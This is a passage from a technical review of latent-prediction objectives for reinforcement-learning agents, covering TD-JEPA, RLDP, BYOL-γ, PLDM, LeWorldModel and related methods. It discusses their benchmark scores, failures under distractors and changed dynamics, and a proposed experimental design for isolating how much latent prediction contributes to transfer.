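Bagatella and colleagues analysed a simplified version of TD-JEPA with linear predictors that do not take actions as input. They extended Tang and colleagues' proof about collapse to cover targets that include the predictor's own output. If the predictors are always optimal for the current encoders and training proceeds in infinitely small steps, $\phi^\top\phi$ and $\psi^\top\psi$ never change, so encoders that start with independent columns cannot collapse.

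The low-rank result needs three more assumptions: the data contain all states equally often, the columns of each encoder are orthonormal, and every policy has a symmetric transition matrix. Under these assumptions, the latent-prediction loss has the same gradients as a temporal-difference loss that fits the approximation to M directly. As with one-step prediction, training can still fail to reach the best solution.

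A good approximation limits the error in the values of every reward:

$$\max_{\|r\| \le 1}\ \mathbb{E}_z \big\| V_r^{\pi_z} - \hat V_r^{\pi_z} \big\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_z \big\| \phi\, T_z \psi^\top - M^{\pi_z} \big\|_F^2$$

The right-hand side is the total squared error over all entries of the matrix. Training reduces the temporal-difference error instead, and the proof relates the two through a factor of $n/(1-\gamma)^2$. With γ = 0.98, as in some of the experiments, the factor is 2,500 times the number of states, so even a small training error gives only a weak guarantee.

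The researchers showed how to remove the symmetry assumption, but the modified algorithm must predict backwards in time when training ψ, and they found no practical way to do this with data from other policies. The TD-JEPA agent they tested predicts only forwards, so the theory motivates its design but doesn't fully cover it.

### Scores on ExoRL and OGBench

The experiments used 13 datasets and 65 tasks. Four datasets come from ExoRL, a collection of recordings in which exploring agents visited a wide range of states in the Control Suite's environments. The test rewards include ones for making Walker stand, walk, run and flip. The other nine datasets come from OGBench, where a four-legged robot navigates mazes and a robot arm handles objects. OGBench's recordings cover fewer behaviours, and its tasks are to reach particular goals, which the researchers expressed as rewards. The researchers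 trained each method separately on numerical states and on images.

The comparison covered seven other ways of learning features:

- Laplacian features are similar for successive states and dissimilar for unrelated ones.
- HILP places two states' latents at a distance that reflects how many steps separate them.
- Forward-backward (FB) learns two networks whose dot product estimates how often a policy will visit a state. Its loss is contrastive.
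- ICVF approximates successor measures with a loss based on reaching goals.
- RLDP, which Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, predicts the next five latents from the actions taken.
- BYOL predicts the latent one step ahead.
- BYOL-γ predicts a latent from the discounted future of the behaviour in the data.

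BYOL, BYOL-γ and ICVF were not originally zero-shot methods, so Bagatella and colleagues added successor features and policies to them. These are the average scores, out of 1,000 for the Control Suite and in per cent of successful attempts for OGBench:

| Method | Control Suite, images | Control Suite, states | OGBench, images | OGBench, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 293 | 591 | 30.6 | 14.8 |
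| ICVF | 439 | 619 | 25.2 | 30.9 |
| HILP | 391 | 620 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| FB | 456 | 648 | 39.9 | 39.0 |
| RLDP | 526 | 610 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| BYOL | 514 | 619 | 40.3 | 26.4 |
| BYOL-γ | 582 | 645 | 41.6 | 30.4 |
| TD-JEPA | 629 | 661 | 41.3 | 38.0 |

TD-JEPA has a clear lead only on the Control Suite with images, where the four latent-prediction methods also take the top four places. On the Control Suite with states, it leads FB by 13 points, with standard errors of 6 and 4. HILP scored 659 there, level with TD-JEPA, when it used raw states without a state encoder. On OGBench, BYOL-γ matched TD-JEPA from images, and FB and HILP matched it from states.

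TD-JEPA did much worse than some other methods on certain datasets. When moving a single cube, with states as input, it succeeded in 34% of attempts, compared with 74% for HILP and 79% for BYOL-γ. With two cubes, TD-JEPA succeeded in 4% and HILP in 20%. On the "explore" recordings of a medium-sized maze, TD-JEPA reached 20% and FB 52%.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight because the researchers tried four or six settings of each method and reported the best for each domain. Scores also depend heavily on implementation, since with this tuning and a shared architecture, RLDP's scores from images were about 2.4 times those published earlier for the same tasks.

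The OGBench scores are also a less direct test of the state encoder, because its latents affected the policies only through the value estimates. The OGBench policies took raw states or the output of the first image-processing layers as input.

### One step, many steps and separate encoders

The most direct comparison of prediction horizons is between BYOL and BYOL-γ, which differ in how far ahead they predict. Long-run prediction raised the Control Suite score by 69 points with images and 27 with states. On OGBench, it raised success by 1.3 percentage points with images and 4.0 with states. The OGBench gain with states came entirely from the single-cube dataset, where success rose from 22% to 79%. Average success on the other eight datasets fell from 27.0% to 24.3%.

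TD-JEPA goes further by predicting the future under each of its own policies instead of the behaviour in the data. It outscored BYOL-γ by 46 points on the Control Suite with images, but it also trains its two encoders to predict each other's outputs. Bagatella and colleagues tested two variants that use one encoder for both states and tasks:

| Variant | Control Suite, images | Control Suite, states | OGBench, images | OGBench, states |
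|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-JEPA, separate encoders | 629 | 661 | 41.3 | 38.0 |
| TD-JEPA, one encoder | 598 | 658 | 39.7 | 35.2 |
| One encoder, contrastive loss | 437 | 586 | 33.9 | 35.6 |

Separate encoders account for 31 of the 46 points. The remaining 15 or so may come from predicting the agent's own policies, though the single-encoder variant and BYOL-γ differ in other ways too.

The contrastive variant is the better test of latent prediction itself, because it estimates the same long-run quantity with the same kind of networks but a different loss. Latent prediction did much better on the Control Suite and on OGBench with images, and equally well on OGBench with states. This is good evidence that the form of the loss matters for unseen rewards, especially when the agent learns from images. Because both variants learn about the future, the comparison does not show what would happen without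 any prediction.

The researchers also trained the pretrained agents further from images, on the hardest task in each Control Suite domain. These agents learned much faster than agents trained from scratch. Loading only the encoder's weights, with a new actor and critic, also sped up learning. The encoder alone therefore helped agents learn with a new reward, which the fine-tuning experiments with TD-MPC2 and Newt could not establish. FB's encoder helped too, so this benefit does not depend on latent prediction.

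### RLDP: predicting the next few latents

RLDP is simpler than TD-JEPA, because its encoder does not depend on any policy. Jajoo and colleagues train the encoder first, freeze it, and only then learn the successor features and policies. The encoder's loss is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| h_t - \bar\phi(s_t) \big\|^2 + \lambda\, \big\| \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top] - I \big\|_F^2$$

where $h_t$ is the latent after t steps of prediction, $\bar\phi$ is an older copy of the encoder and I is the identity matrix. The second term is an orthogonality penalty, which keeps the features varied and uncorrelated.

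When latent prediction was used without the penalty, the latents of different states became steadily more alike during training, even with older copies as targets. This mild collapse reduces the range of rewards that the features can express. A penalty weight of just 0.01 largely prevented the collapse and significantly improved returns.

The researchers tested RLDP on ExoRL data against FB, a related method called PSM, and an encoder with random, untrained weights. These are the averages over four tasks per domain:

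| Domain | Untrained encoder | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Pointmass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
| All 16 tasks | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

RLDP matched the more complex methods on average, although FB scored 977 on Walker's flip task and RLDP scored 493. Training the encoder more than tripled the average score, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of latent prediction because the untrained encoder also lacks the orthogonality penalty. Training the encoder with the penalty alone would be a better control.

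RLDP scored about the same whether it predicted 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, whereas BYOL-γ improved on BYOL. The methods' different prediction targets may explain this apparent conflict. RLDP predicts each later latent separately, while BYOL-γ in effect predicts a discounted average of them. In the linear model, only predicting the average changes which features the ideal encoder keeps.

Jajoo and colleagues expected RLDP to have an advantage with narrow data. FB's encoder learns from the actions its own policies would choose, and its estimates can be badly wrong if the data never include those actions. RLDP's encoder learns only from recorded actions. RLDP outperformed all the other methods on five of six datasets from partly trained or expert agents. Adding temporal-difference updates to the encoder's training made the resulting policies worse. But FB beat RLDP by 12 percentage points on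 OGBench's narrow data when both learned from states.

### Latent prediction for recognising a task

TD-JEPA and RLDP need a set of states labelled with rewards. A meta-learning agent instead infers the task from its own recent experience. *Contextual Latent World Models for Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) adds latent prediction to this step. Its agent, SPC, learns from recordings, with rewards, of 20 related tasks. A task encoder turns a set of transitions into a task vector, and a world model uses that vector to predict latents and rewards five steps ahead, although SPC does not plan. The task encoder learns from the prediction errors and from a contrastive loss that separates the vectors of different tasks.

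The researchers trained the task encoder with each loss alone and with both. The table gives the returns on tasks outside the training range, after the agent had gathered a few episodes of experience:

| What varies between tasks | Contrastive only | Prediction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: direction | 363 | 204 | 402 |
| Cheetah: speed | 755 | 487 | 968 |
| Finger: speed | 869 | 767 | 979 |
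| Walker: speed | 783 | 508 | 833 |
| Cheetah: body length and speed | 865 | 867 | 861 |
| Finger: link length and speed | 810 | 838 | 851 |
| Walker: body length and speed | 793 | 757 | 792 |

Adding prediction to the contrastive loss raised the average from 748 to 812. On new tasks within the training range, the average hardly changed (891 without prediction, 897 with it). Most of the gain outside the range came from Cheetah and Finger speed, where the new target speeds lay between those seen in training.

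The gain on those two probably comes from reward prediction. Their physics is the same in every task, so knowing the target speed helps predict the reward but not the next latent. Where body length also varied, the next latent did depend on the task, but adding prediction made little difference.

All three versions used the same observation encoder, trained by the world model, so this ablation did not remove latent prediction for observations. A rougher comparison suggests that latent prediction matters more for observations. DORA, an earlier method with the same contrastive loss but no observation encoder, averaged 651 on new tasks within the training range, compared with 891 for the contrastive-only version in the same seven environments. But the observation encoder also learns from reward prediction and makes the agent larger, and either could explain part of the difference.

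### Limits set by the dynamics, the data and the features

In the TD-JEPA and RLDP experiments, the body and dynamics were the same at test time as in pretraining, and only the reward changed. This restriction is part of the method, because successor features depend on the dynamics. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines behavioural foundation models for a single given dynamical system. If the floor turned icy in the walking example, the agent would keep using (5, 9) as the successor features of careful walking when the true ones had fallen to, say, (3, 6). Some of SPC's tasks change friction, mass or body length, but SPC was trained on many variations of these.

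The recorded data also limits transfer. When TD-JEPA learned from images to navigate the same medium-sized maze, it succeeded in 97% of attempts with the "navigate" dataset, 84% with "stitch" and 0.2% with "explore". The agents that collected the ExoRL data had already visited a wide range of states, so success there is weak evidence of success on rewards that depend on places or movements missing from the data.

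Jajoo and colleagues' bound for one-step RLDP makes this dependence explicit. If the policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, its shortfall from the optimal return is at most

$$\frac{D\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{L}{1 - \sqrt{L/\lambda}}}$$

where L is the encoder's loss, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and D measures how differently the optimal and learned policies behave, relative to the data. D can be infinite if either policy uses actions missing from the data, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Even with good coverage, the guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99, D = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, no shortfall can exceed 200, and the bound falls below that only if L is under about 0.0004. The latents in the main experiments had a squared length of 512, so prediction would have to be almost perfect.

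The bound also assumes that the reward is linear in the latents, so it again matters whether the features span the reward. As in the four-state ring, training on top of the features cannot recover a distinction they leave out. Suppose a new task rewards the walking robot only for moving at a speed of exactly 1, and the labelled states are upright with speeds of 0, 1 and 2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Least squares then gives speed a weight of 0 and uprightness a weight of 1/3, so the agent would stay upright but have no preference among speeds. Adding more labelled states at these three speeds, in equal numbers, would give the same weights. The agent would need a feature that distinguishes a speed of 1 from both slower and faster movement.

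## Unseen goals and changed environments: behaviour cloning and latent planning

In the TD-JEPA experiments, only the reward was new. Other experiments used new pairings of start and goal, mazes, colours or physics. Latent prediction clearly helped with new pairings of start and goal, the mildest of these changes, where an agent had to combine parts of routes it had already seen. Agents that plan in latent space also reached goals in unseen mazes, but they often failed when the appearance or dynamics changed. A lack of training data explains only some of these failures.

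### Combining parts of recorded routes

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded actions. In the goal-conditioned version, the policy receives the current state and a goal, which during training is always a later state from the same recording. The policy is therefore never directly trained to reach a goal that appears only in a different recording.

Suppose one recording goes from A through a junction W to B, and another goes from C through W to D. Together they cover the route from A to D, but the agent has never seen A paired with the goal D. If the encoder gives D a latent close to that of W, the policy at A will choose roughly the action it learned for reaching W. From W, it can use the actions it learned from the second recording to reach D.

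Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, designed a latent-prediction loss to produce such latents. This is BYOL-γ, which Bagatella and colleagues later compared with TD-JEPA. It predicts the latent of a state k steps ahead, where k is random, and also predicts backwards:

$$L = \ell\big(g(f(s_t), a_t),\ \bar f(s_{t+k})\big) + \ell\big(b(f(s_{t+k})),\ \bar f(s_t)\big), \qquad P(k) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}$$

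g and b are the forward and backward predictors, $\bar f$ is the encoder treated as a fixed target, and ℓ measures the mismatch between two vectors. k averages 10 steps when γ = 0.9 and is always 1 when γ = 0, as in ordinary latent prediction. Training adds this loss to the agent's imitation loss. The imitation loss also discourages collapse, because the policy could not predict actions from a constant latent.

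As in the linear model, predicting far ahead favours slowly changing features, so states that soon lead to one another get similar latents. W occurs in both recordings, so it links A to D even though they never occur together. A contrastive loss works against this link by pushing the latents of A and D apart, because it treats states from different recordings only as negative examples.

Lawson and colleagues tested the loss on OGBench. In its "stitch" datasets, each recording crosses at most four cells of a maze, but the test routes are longer. The table shows average success rates as percentages. Five tasks used numerical states and three used images.

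| Training | States | Images | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 21 | 34 | 26 |
| + one-step latent prediction | 23 | 32 | 26 |
| + contrastive loss (TRA) | 26 | 28 | 27 |
| + temporal-difference loss (TD-SR) | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| + BYOL-γ | 33 | 37 | 35 |

TD-SR estimates how often one state leads to another. Its temporal-difference updates can carry information between recordings that share a state, but BYOL-γ did about as well without such updates.

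Most of the gain came from mazes with numerical states. Success rose from 29% to 51% for a humanoid in a medium maze, and from 3% to 19% for a four-legged robot in a large one. With images, the four-legged robot improved by only one or two percentage points. As the distance to the goal increased, success fell most slowly with BYOL-γ, but no method reached the most distant goals in a giant maze, where a route could require combining parts of about eight recordings.

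This comes close to a clean ablation of latent prediction. The data and the imitation loss are the same with and without BYOL-γ, and there is no reward, value function or planner. The policy acts only on the latents of the current state and the goal, and the predictors are not used at test time, so the loss can only help through the encoder. Tuning did favour BYOL-γ, because the researchers tried four weights for each auxiliary loss and reported the best for each environment, while plain behaviour cloning had no such weight to tune. This advantage is unlikely to account for a gain of 22 points.

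The gain over behaviour cloning depended on predicting far ahead. Setting γ to 0, which gives the usual one-step loss, lowered the average on seven tasks from 33% to 24%, no better than behaviour cloning. Removing either the action input or the backward prediction left the average at 33%. The gain therefore supports long-range latent prediction, and only for new combinations of familiar states in a familiar maze.

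### Planning in unseen mazes

An agent with a latent world model can also reach a new goal by planning. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained such a model, PLDM, on recordings without rewards. Besides latent prediction, its loss keeps the latents varied and requires a small network to recover each action from successive latents. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

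$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| \hat z_t - f(o_{\text{goal}}) \big\|$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the predicted latent after t steps.

Their first environment has two rooms joined by a door, and the goal is always in the other room. With good data, PLDM succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, less often than any of the five methods that learn a policy instead. The researchers then restricted each recording to a single room. PLDM fell to 34.4%, while four of the other methods fell from 86–96% to 8–26%. The fifth, HILP, scored 100% with both datasets, so the restricted data were still enough to solve the task and PLDM's 45-point drop was avoidable.

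PLDM did better when the task itself changed. To make the agent avoid a pursuer, Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the planning cost so that the agent moved away from the pursuer's latent. Without further training, PLDM escaped more successfully than HILP.

The hardest test used unseen mazes. The researchers trained each method on 5, 10, 20 or 40 random layouts, always with a million transitions in total. They measured a test maze's novelty by how many of its 16 cells would have to change to match the nearest training maze. PLDM generalised best, even from five layouts, and the other methods' performance fell more as novelty increased. All the methods had succeeded in at least 97% of attempts when trained and tested on one fixed maze, so the other methods failed because the layouts were new.

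This is good evidence that a whole planning agent can transfer to new layouts, but it does not isolate the effect of latent prediction, because PLDM's architecture also suited the problem. In these mazes its latent is a 26-by-26 grid, and its predictor applies the same small filters everywhere on the grid, so it can learn the local rule that walls stop movement and apply it wherever the walls are. The study did not include a planner that had the same architecture but predicted pixels, which might also have generalised. Planning was also about 100 times slower than running a policy.

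### LeWorldModel: a simpler loss for learning from pixels

PLDM's loss has many terms to balance. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, reduced the recipe to two:

$$L = \big\| g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \big\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

LeWM's loss has two terms. The first is the latent prediction error, and the second, SIGReg, prevents collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same latent. SIGReg projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and penalises each projection for departing from a normal distribution. A collapsed encoder would incur a large penalty, so LeWM needs neither a stop-gradient nor a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The model has 15 million parameters and encodes each image as 192 numbers.

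LeWM had an 18% higher success rate than PLDM on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a block into a target position. Probes recovered physical quantities from its latents, and a measure of surprise in latent space reliably detected physically implausible events. These tests show that LeWM learns useful information about the environment it trains on. Later papers used it as a baseline in tests with more difficult images or physics.

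### Distractors and new colours

In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image without covering anything relevant to the task. They compared LeWM, SMWM (which replaces SIGReg with an inverse-dynamics loss) and their own model, CF-JEPA. The table gives success rates in per cent. The clean scores for LeWM and SMWM come from the papers that introduced those models.

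| Task | LeWM: clean | LeWM: distractors | SMWM: clean | SMWM: distractors | CF-JEPA: clean | CF-JEPA: distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 86 | 7 | 66 | 10 | 61 | 48 |
| PushT | 96 | 1 | 83 | 86 | 78 | 87 |
| Cube (robot arm) | 74 | 42 | 84 | 84 | 81 | 85 |
| TwoRoom | 87 | 33 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 95 |

On PushT, LeWM lost 95 points and CF-JEPA regained 86 of them. On Reacher, LeWM lost 79 and CF-JEPA regained 41.

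CF-JEPA divides its latent into two parts. The first predicts its own future using the action, and the action the agent took must be recoverable from it. The second predicts its own future without the action, and an adversarial loss removes information about the action from it. The planner uses only the first part, so the model can encode the rectangles in the second without affecting the plan.

The inverse-dynamics loss accounts for most of the recovery, since SMWM did about as well as CF-JEPA on three of the four tasks. The divided latent mattered more on Reacher, where the arm is thin, and when there were more rectangles. With 64 rectangles on PushT, CF-JEPA scored 57% and SMWM 27%. Cube is a weak test of perception, because its planner can send the gripper to a position without using the current image, and hiding the whole scene did not change success there.

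All the models had trained on images with distractors, so the table shows a failure to learn rather than a failure to transfer. Voelcker and colleagues' analysis of predictable distractors gives a partial explanation, since a rectangle moving at constant speed could crowd the arm out of a small latent. But LeWM has 192 dimensions, which should be enough for the rectangles and the arm. Byrd and colleagues measured how many dimensions it used with the participation ratio,

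$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The ratio equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. On Reacher, distractors reduced it from 48.2 to 2.2 for LeWM and from 42.3 to 12.9 for CF-JEPA. SIGReg had therefore failed to keep LeWM's latents varied. A low ratio is not always fatal, however, because SMWM reached 66% on clean images with a ratio of only 3.7.

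LeWM can fail even when there are no distractors. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), it succeeded in 98% of attempts on PushT but in only 3 of 1,200 on a benchmark where most of the image stays still. Probes failed to detect the pusher or the objects in LeWM's latents. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised success from 0.3% to 34.8%.

Changing colours at test time measures transfer more directly. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026), a model with inverse dynamics reached 77.2% success on familiar colours after ten epochs of training, but only 13.4% on colours absent from training. The plain latent-prediction model reached 9.1% on familiar colours and 4.2% on unseen ones. The loss does little to make the encoder discard colour, because an object's colour normally stays the same throughout an episode and is therefore perfectly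 predictable. Probes could still read colour from the latents.

*AdaJEPA* (2026) reports that performance also drops substantially on unseen shapes when the model's weights are fixed. Updating the model on its latest experience each time it planned nearly doubled its success rate.

### Changed dynamics

If a floor becomes more slippery, the image may look the same while the effects of actions change. Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, explain why training on many kinds of physics does not solve this by itself. A predictor trained on squared error learns the average outcome over all the environments that its input could have come from:

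$$g^*(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \mid h}\big[\, \mathbb{E}[z_{t+1} \mid h, \xi]\, \big]$$

Here h is the recent history of latents and actions, and ξ stands for hidden properties such as friction. Suppose a command to push forward sends the pusher 30° to the left in half of the training environments and 30° to the right in the other half. If h doesn't show which kind of environment the agent is in, the best prediction is straight ahead, which is wrong in both.

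LeMémoire adds a memory to a latent world model. The memory stores each of the agent's actions with its outcome and keeps them across episodes. A small network summarises the memory as a code, which the predictor uses to adjust its predictions. No weights change at test time, and the image encoder stays frozen even while the memory network is trained.

The researchers built 82 test conditions across PushT, Reacher and Cube. Some changed physical properties within the range used in training, some went beyond it, and some introduced new kinds of change or combined several. These are the success rates on PushT, in per cent, with LeWM as the underlying model:

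| Model | Within range | Beyond range | New kinds | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeWM | 64.9 | 54.3 | 76.5 | 32.7 |
| LeWM trained on varied dynamics | 56.3 | 50.3 | 66.5 | 32.0 |
| LeMémoire | 86.3 | 72.3 | 84.5 | 53.2 |
| LeMémoire, memory emptied | 63.6 | 56.4 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| LeMémoire, another environment's memory | 58.1 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 19.8 |

LeWM's published score on ordinary PushT is 96%, so it lost about 42 points beyond the training range and 63 on combinations. LeMémoire regained about 18 of those 42 points and 20 of those 63. The comparison with ordinary PushT is rough because the 96% comes from a different set of test episodes. Emptying the memory removed most of the benefit, and on combinations, using a memory from the wrong environment was worse than having none, so the agent was using the content of its memory.

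This result is informative about transfer because the encoder was frozen. With the right correction to the predictor, the model could plan under physics the encoder had never seen, so the latents still contained enough information and much of the original failure came from the predictor. The result does not show that latent prediction produces such an encoder better than other losses do, because both models used latent prediction.

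The benefit of the memory also depended on the starting model. With a second latent world model, temporal straightening, success beyond the training range rose from 35.0% to 62.3% on Reacher but only from 66.2% to 66.9% on PushT. The LeWM version for PushT had extra help in training from the true physical parameters, and without them it scored 65.7% beyond the training range.

Adaptation works better when it lasts longer than one episode. Beyond the range, clearing LeMémoire's memory after every episode lowered success from 72.3% to 59.8%. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) updates the model's weights instead and keeps the updates between episodes. With the agent's actions rotated on PushT, a frozen model scored 8.0%, AdaJEPA (which resets after each episode) scored 12.1%, and JEPA-TTT scored 49.0% at its best. Averaged over all the shifts tested, their best scores were 26.7%, 29.7% and 67.8%, respectively.

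### Is missing data the cause?

World models that generate images also make errors in unfamiliar situations. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang argue that these errors come mainly from gaps in the training data. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on videos of 200 control tasks. They mapped its errors on four tasks and found them concentrated where the agent had rarely been. Three signals computed inside the model also correlated with the quality of its predicted videos, at about 0.80 in absolute value. These results show that the errors are predictable, but they do not by themselves show that missing data caused them.

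The experiments with new data are stronger evidence. On ten unseen tasks, the squared error of the model's image reconstructions was roughly 120 times as large as on familiar tasks. In a new maze, the model could place the agent and goal correctly but draw the walls of an old one. Fine-tuning the model on 50 new recordings per task brought its reconstructions close to the quality on familiar tasks.

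Planning improved less, and only with some kinds of recordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.276 before fine-tuning, while random actions scored 0.118. Recordings by experts or human players raised the model's score to 0.362. Recordings that the model chose by targeting its own likely errors raised it to 0.325, but recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.228. Fifty recordings were enough to adapt the images but left much of the control problem unsolved. These averages come from three episodes per task, and no model was trained from scratch for comparison.

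Missing data is a plausible cause of some failures of latent models too, such as those on new colours and shapes. It does not explain LeWM's failure with the moving rectangles, which were present throughout its training, and it does not fully explain the failures under changed dynamics. Training LeWM without a memory on many kinds of physics lowered its scores in all four groups on PushT, because the model had more possibilities to average over and no way to distinguish them.

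Latent prediction is more prone to the first of these problems than image prediction. If the encoder leaves out the arm, an image-prediction loss rises at least slightly. In latent prediction, the target leaves out the arm too, so the loss does not penalise the omission. An inverse-dynamics loss can correct this, because the arm's movement reveals the action, but more recordings of the same kind would not.

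Some failures come from the planner. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* examines a two-room task with a distant door, where minimising the distance to the goal can lead the agent the wrong way. The best of the planners that scored actions by a single latent cost succeeded in 26.5% of attempts. Planners that chose waypoints and used a local controller to reach them succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%. An agent can therefore score poorly at planning on a new task even when the encoder's latents are usable.

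## A test that could isolate the effect of latent prediction

Most of the experiments described so far lack at least one comparison needed to measure what latent prediction contributes to transfer.

| Experiment | New at test time | From-scratch control | Latent prediction alone removed | Encoder frozen at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues, Procgen | Levels | No | Yes | Yes |
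| Anand and colleagues, Meta-World | Rewards and objects | Only for agents without latent prediction | Yes | Not in fine-tuning |
| Schwarzer and colleagues, SGI | At most the reward | Yes | Yes, in pretraining | In one variant |
| Kim and colleagues, Atari-PB | Games | Yes | Only in a contrastive form | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, XTRA | Games | Yes | No | In one variant |
| Hansen and colleagues, TD-MPC2 | Rewards, some objects | Yes | No | No |
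| Hansen and colleagues, Newt | Tasks, some with new bodies | Yes | No | No |
| Shen and colleagues, MACR | Rewards, some objects | No | No | No |
| Obando-Ceron and colleagues, MR.Q | A mixture | No | No | No |
| Bagatella and colleagues, TD-JEPA | Rewards | Only for fine-tuning | Replaced by a contrastive loss | Not in fine-tuning |
| Lawson and colleagues, BYOL-γ | Pairs of start and goal | No | Yes | Yes |
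| Sobal and colleagues, PLDM | Mazes | No | No | Yes |
| Pinon and colleagues, LeMémoire | Dynamics | No | No | Yes |
| Fang and Stachenfeld | Goal, or connections between states | No | Only for new connections | Yes |

None of these experiments trained agents from scratch both with and without latent prediction. As with MR.Q, a better score after fine-tuning could therefore reflect faster learning rather than better transfer. The Procgen and BYOL-γ experiments avoid this problem because their agents did not train on the new problems, but these experiments test only new levels and new start-goal pairs.

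### A frozen-encoder test in a maze

The closest existing design comes from Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a DQN agent to reach one goal in a small maze, which it saw as a 15-by-15 image. They then froze the encoder and trained a new value network to reach each of 173 goals. They repeated this with no auxiliary loss and with each of eight auxiliary losses, including one-step latent prediction.

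The agents all learned the new goals with the same algorithm and no auxiliary loss, so a difference between two pretrained encoders could not come from an auxiliary loss speeding up learning at that stage.

With standard ReLU units, many encoders did better than the from-scratch control on the goals most similar to the training goal, but much worse than the control on dissimilar goals. An average over all the goals would hide this pattern. With FTA, an activation function that turns each number into a sparse vector of 20 numbers, almost every encoder beat its from-scratch control, even without an auxiliary loss. Switching to FTA had a larger effect than any auxiliary loss. Predicting the long-run sum of future latents gave some of the best results with FTA and some of the worst with ReLU, so a test with only one architecture could be misleading.

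This design still leaves the main question open because each encoder learned from a single task, only the goal changed, and the from-scratch agents used no auxiliary loss.

### Four groups of agents

A test with four groups of agents would separate faster learning from better transfer. Two groups pretrain on a suite of tasks, one with latent prediction and one without. The other two start from random weights, one with latent prediction and one without. All four use the same network architecture and train on the same held-out tasks for the same number of steps. The two pretrained groups receive equal amounts of experience and computation during pretraining.

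These invented scores illustrate the calculation:

| | Pretrained | From scratch | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| With latent prediction | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Without latent prediction | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Comparing only the pretrained agents gives latent prediction an advantage of 0.08. But the loss also raises the from-scratch score by 0.05, so that much of the advantage comes from faster learning on any task. The remaining 0.03 is extra transfer:

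$$D = (P_1 - S_1) - (P_0 - S_0) = (0.50 - 0.38) - (0.42 - 0.33) = 0.03$$

P and S are the scores of the pretrained and from-scratch agents, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the loss.

The result is easiest to interpret for an agent that does not plan, such as MR.Q, because removing latent prediction from TD-MPC2 or Newt would also ruin the world model that the planner uses. One solution is to train the predictor in every group but block its gradient from reaching the encoder in the groups without latent prediction. The world model can then still learn, but only the reward-based losses train the encoder. This also keeps network size and training compute nearly equal across groups.

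Many agents have several auxiliary losses, and removing them together would not show which one mattered. For example, the agent in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) predicts future latents, the next observation and short-term values, with a separately weighted loss for each. Even when only latent prediction is removed, the effect depends on which losses remain. In the SGI experiments, latent prediction was harmful by itself but useful alongside inverse dynamics. Testing every combination of three losses, with and without pretraining, would take 16 groups.

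In the four-group test, agents with the loss use it both in pretraining and on the held-out task. The extra 0.03 might therefore arise during fine-tuning, if the loss helps an agent make better use of any pretrained weights. A fifth group, pretrained without the loss but fine-tuned with it, would show whether this is the case. A score of 0.50 would mean that using the loss in pretraining added nothing, while 0.47 would mean that all of the extra transfer came from pretraining.

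The loss might also improve transfer only by helping the agent learn its training tasks more thoroughly. To check this, researchers can compare checkpoints with equal training scores. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they saved each encoder as soon as its agent had completed 100 episodes in a row within the time limit. Agents matched by performance have seen different amounts of data, so researchers should also report the comparison at equal steps.

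The choice of scale can reverse the result. Suppose pretraining raises the score from 0.85 to 0.95 with the latent-prediction loss and from 0.60 to 0.80 without it. The gain is smaller with the loss (0.10 against 0.20), but pretraining removes two thirds of the shortfall from a perfect score with the loss and only half without it. Researchers should choose the scale in advance and use a training budget that leaves most scores well below the maximum.

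### Controls for other explanations

Even if D is positive, the cause could be something that accompanies latent prediction. Additional groups of pretrained agents can test the alternatives.

A group that predicts only rewards would show whether any frequent training signal is enough. Reward prediction was generally not useful in Wang and colleagues' maze, but the reward there was zero everywhere except at the goal. Echchahed and Castro note that reward prediction is most useful when rewards are not sparse, so it could be a much stronger baseline in control tasks that give a reward at every step.

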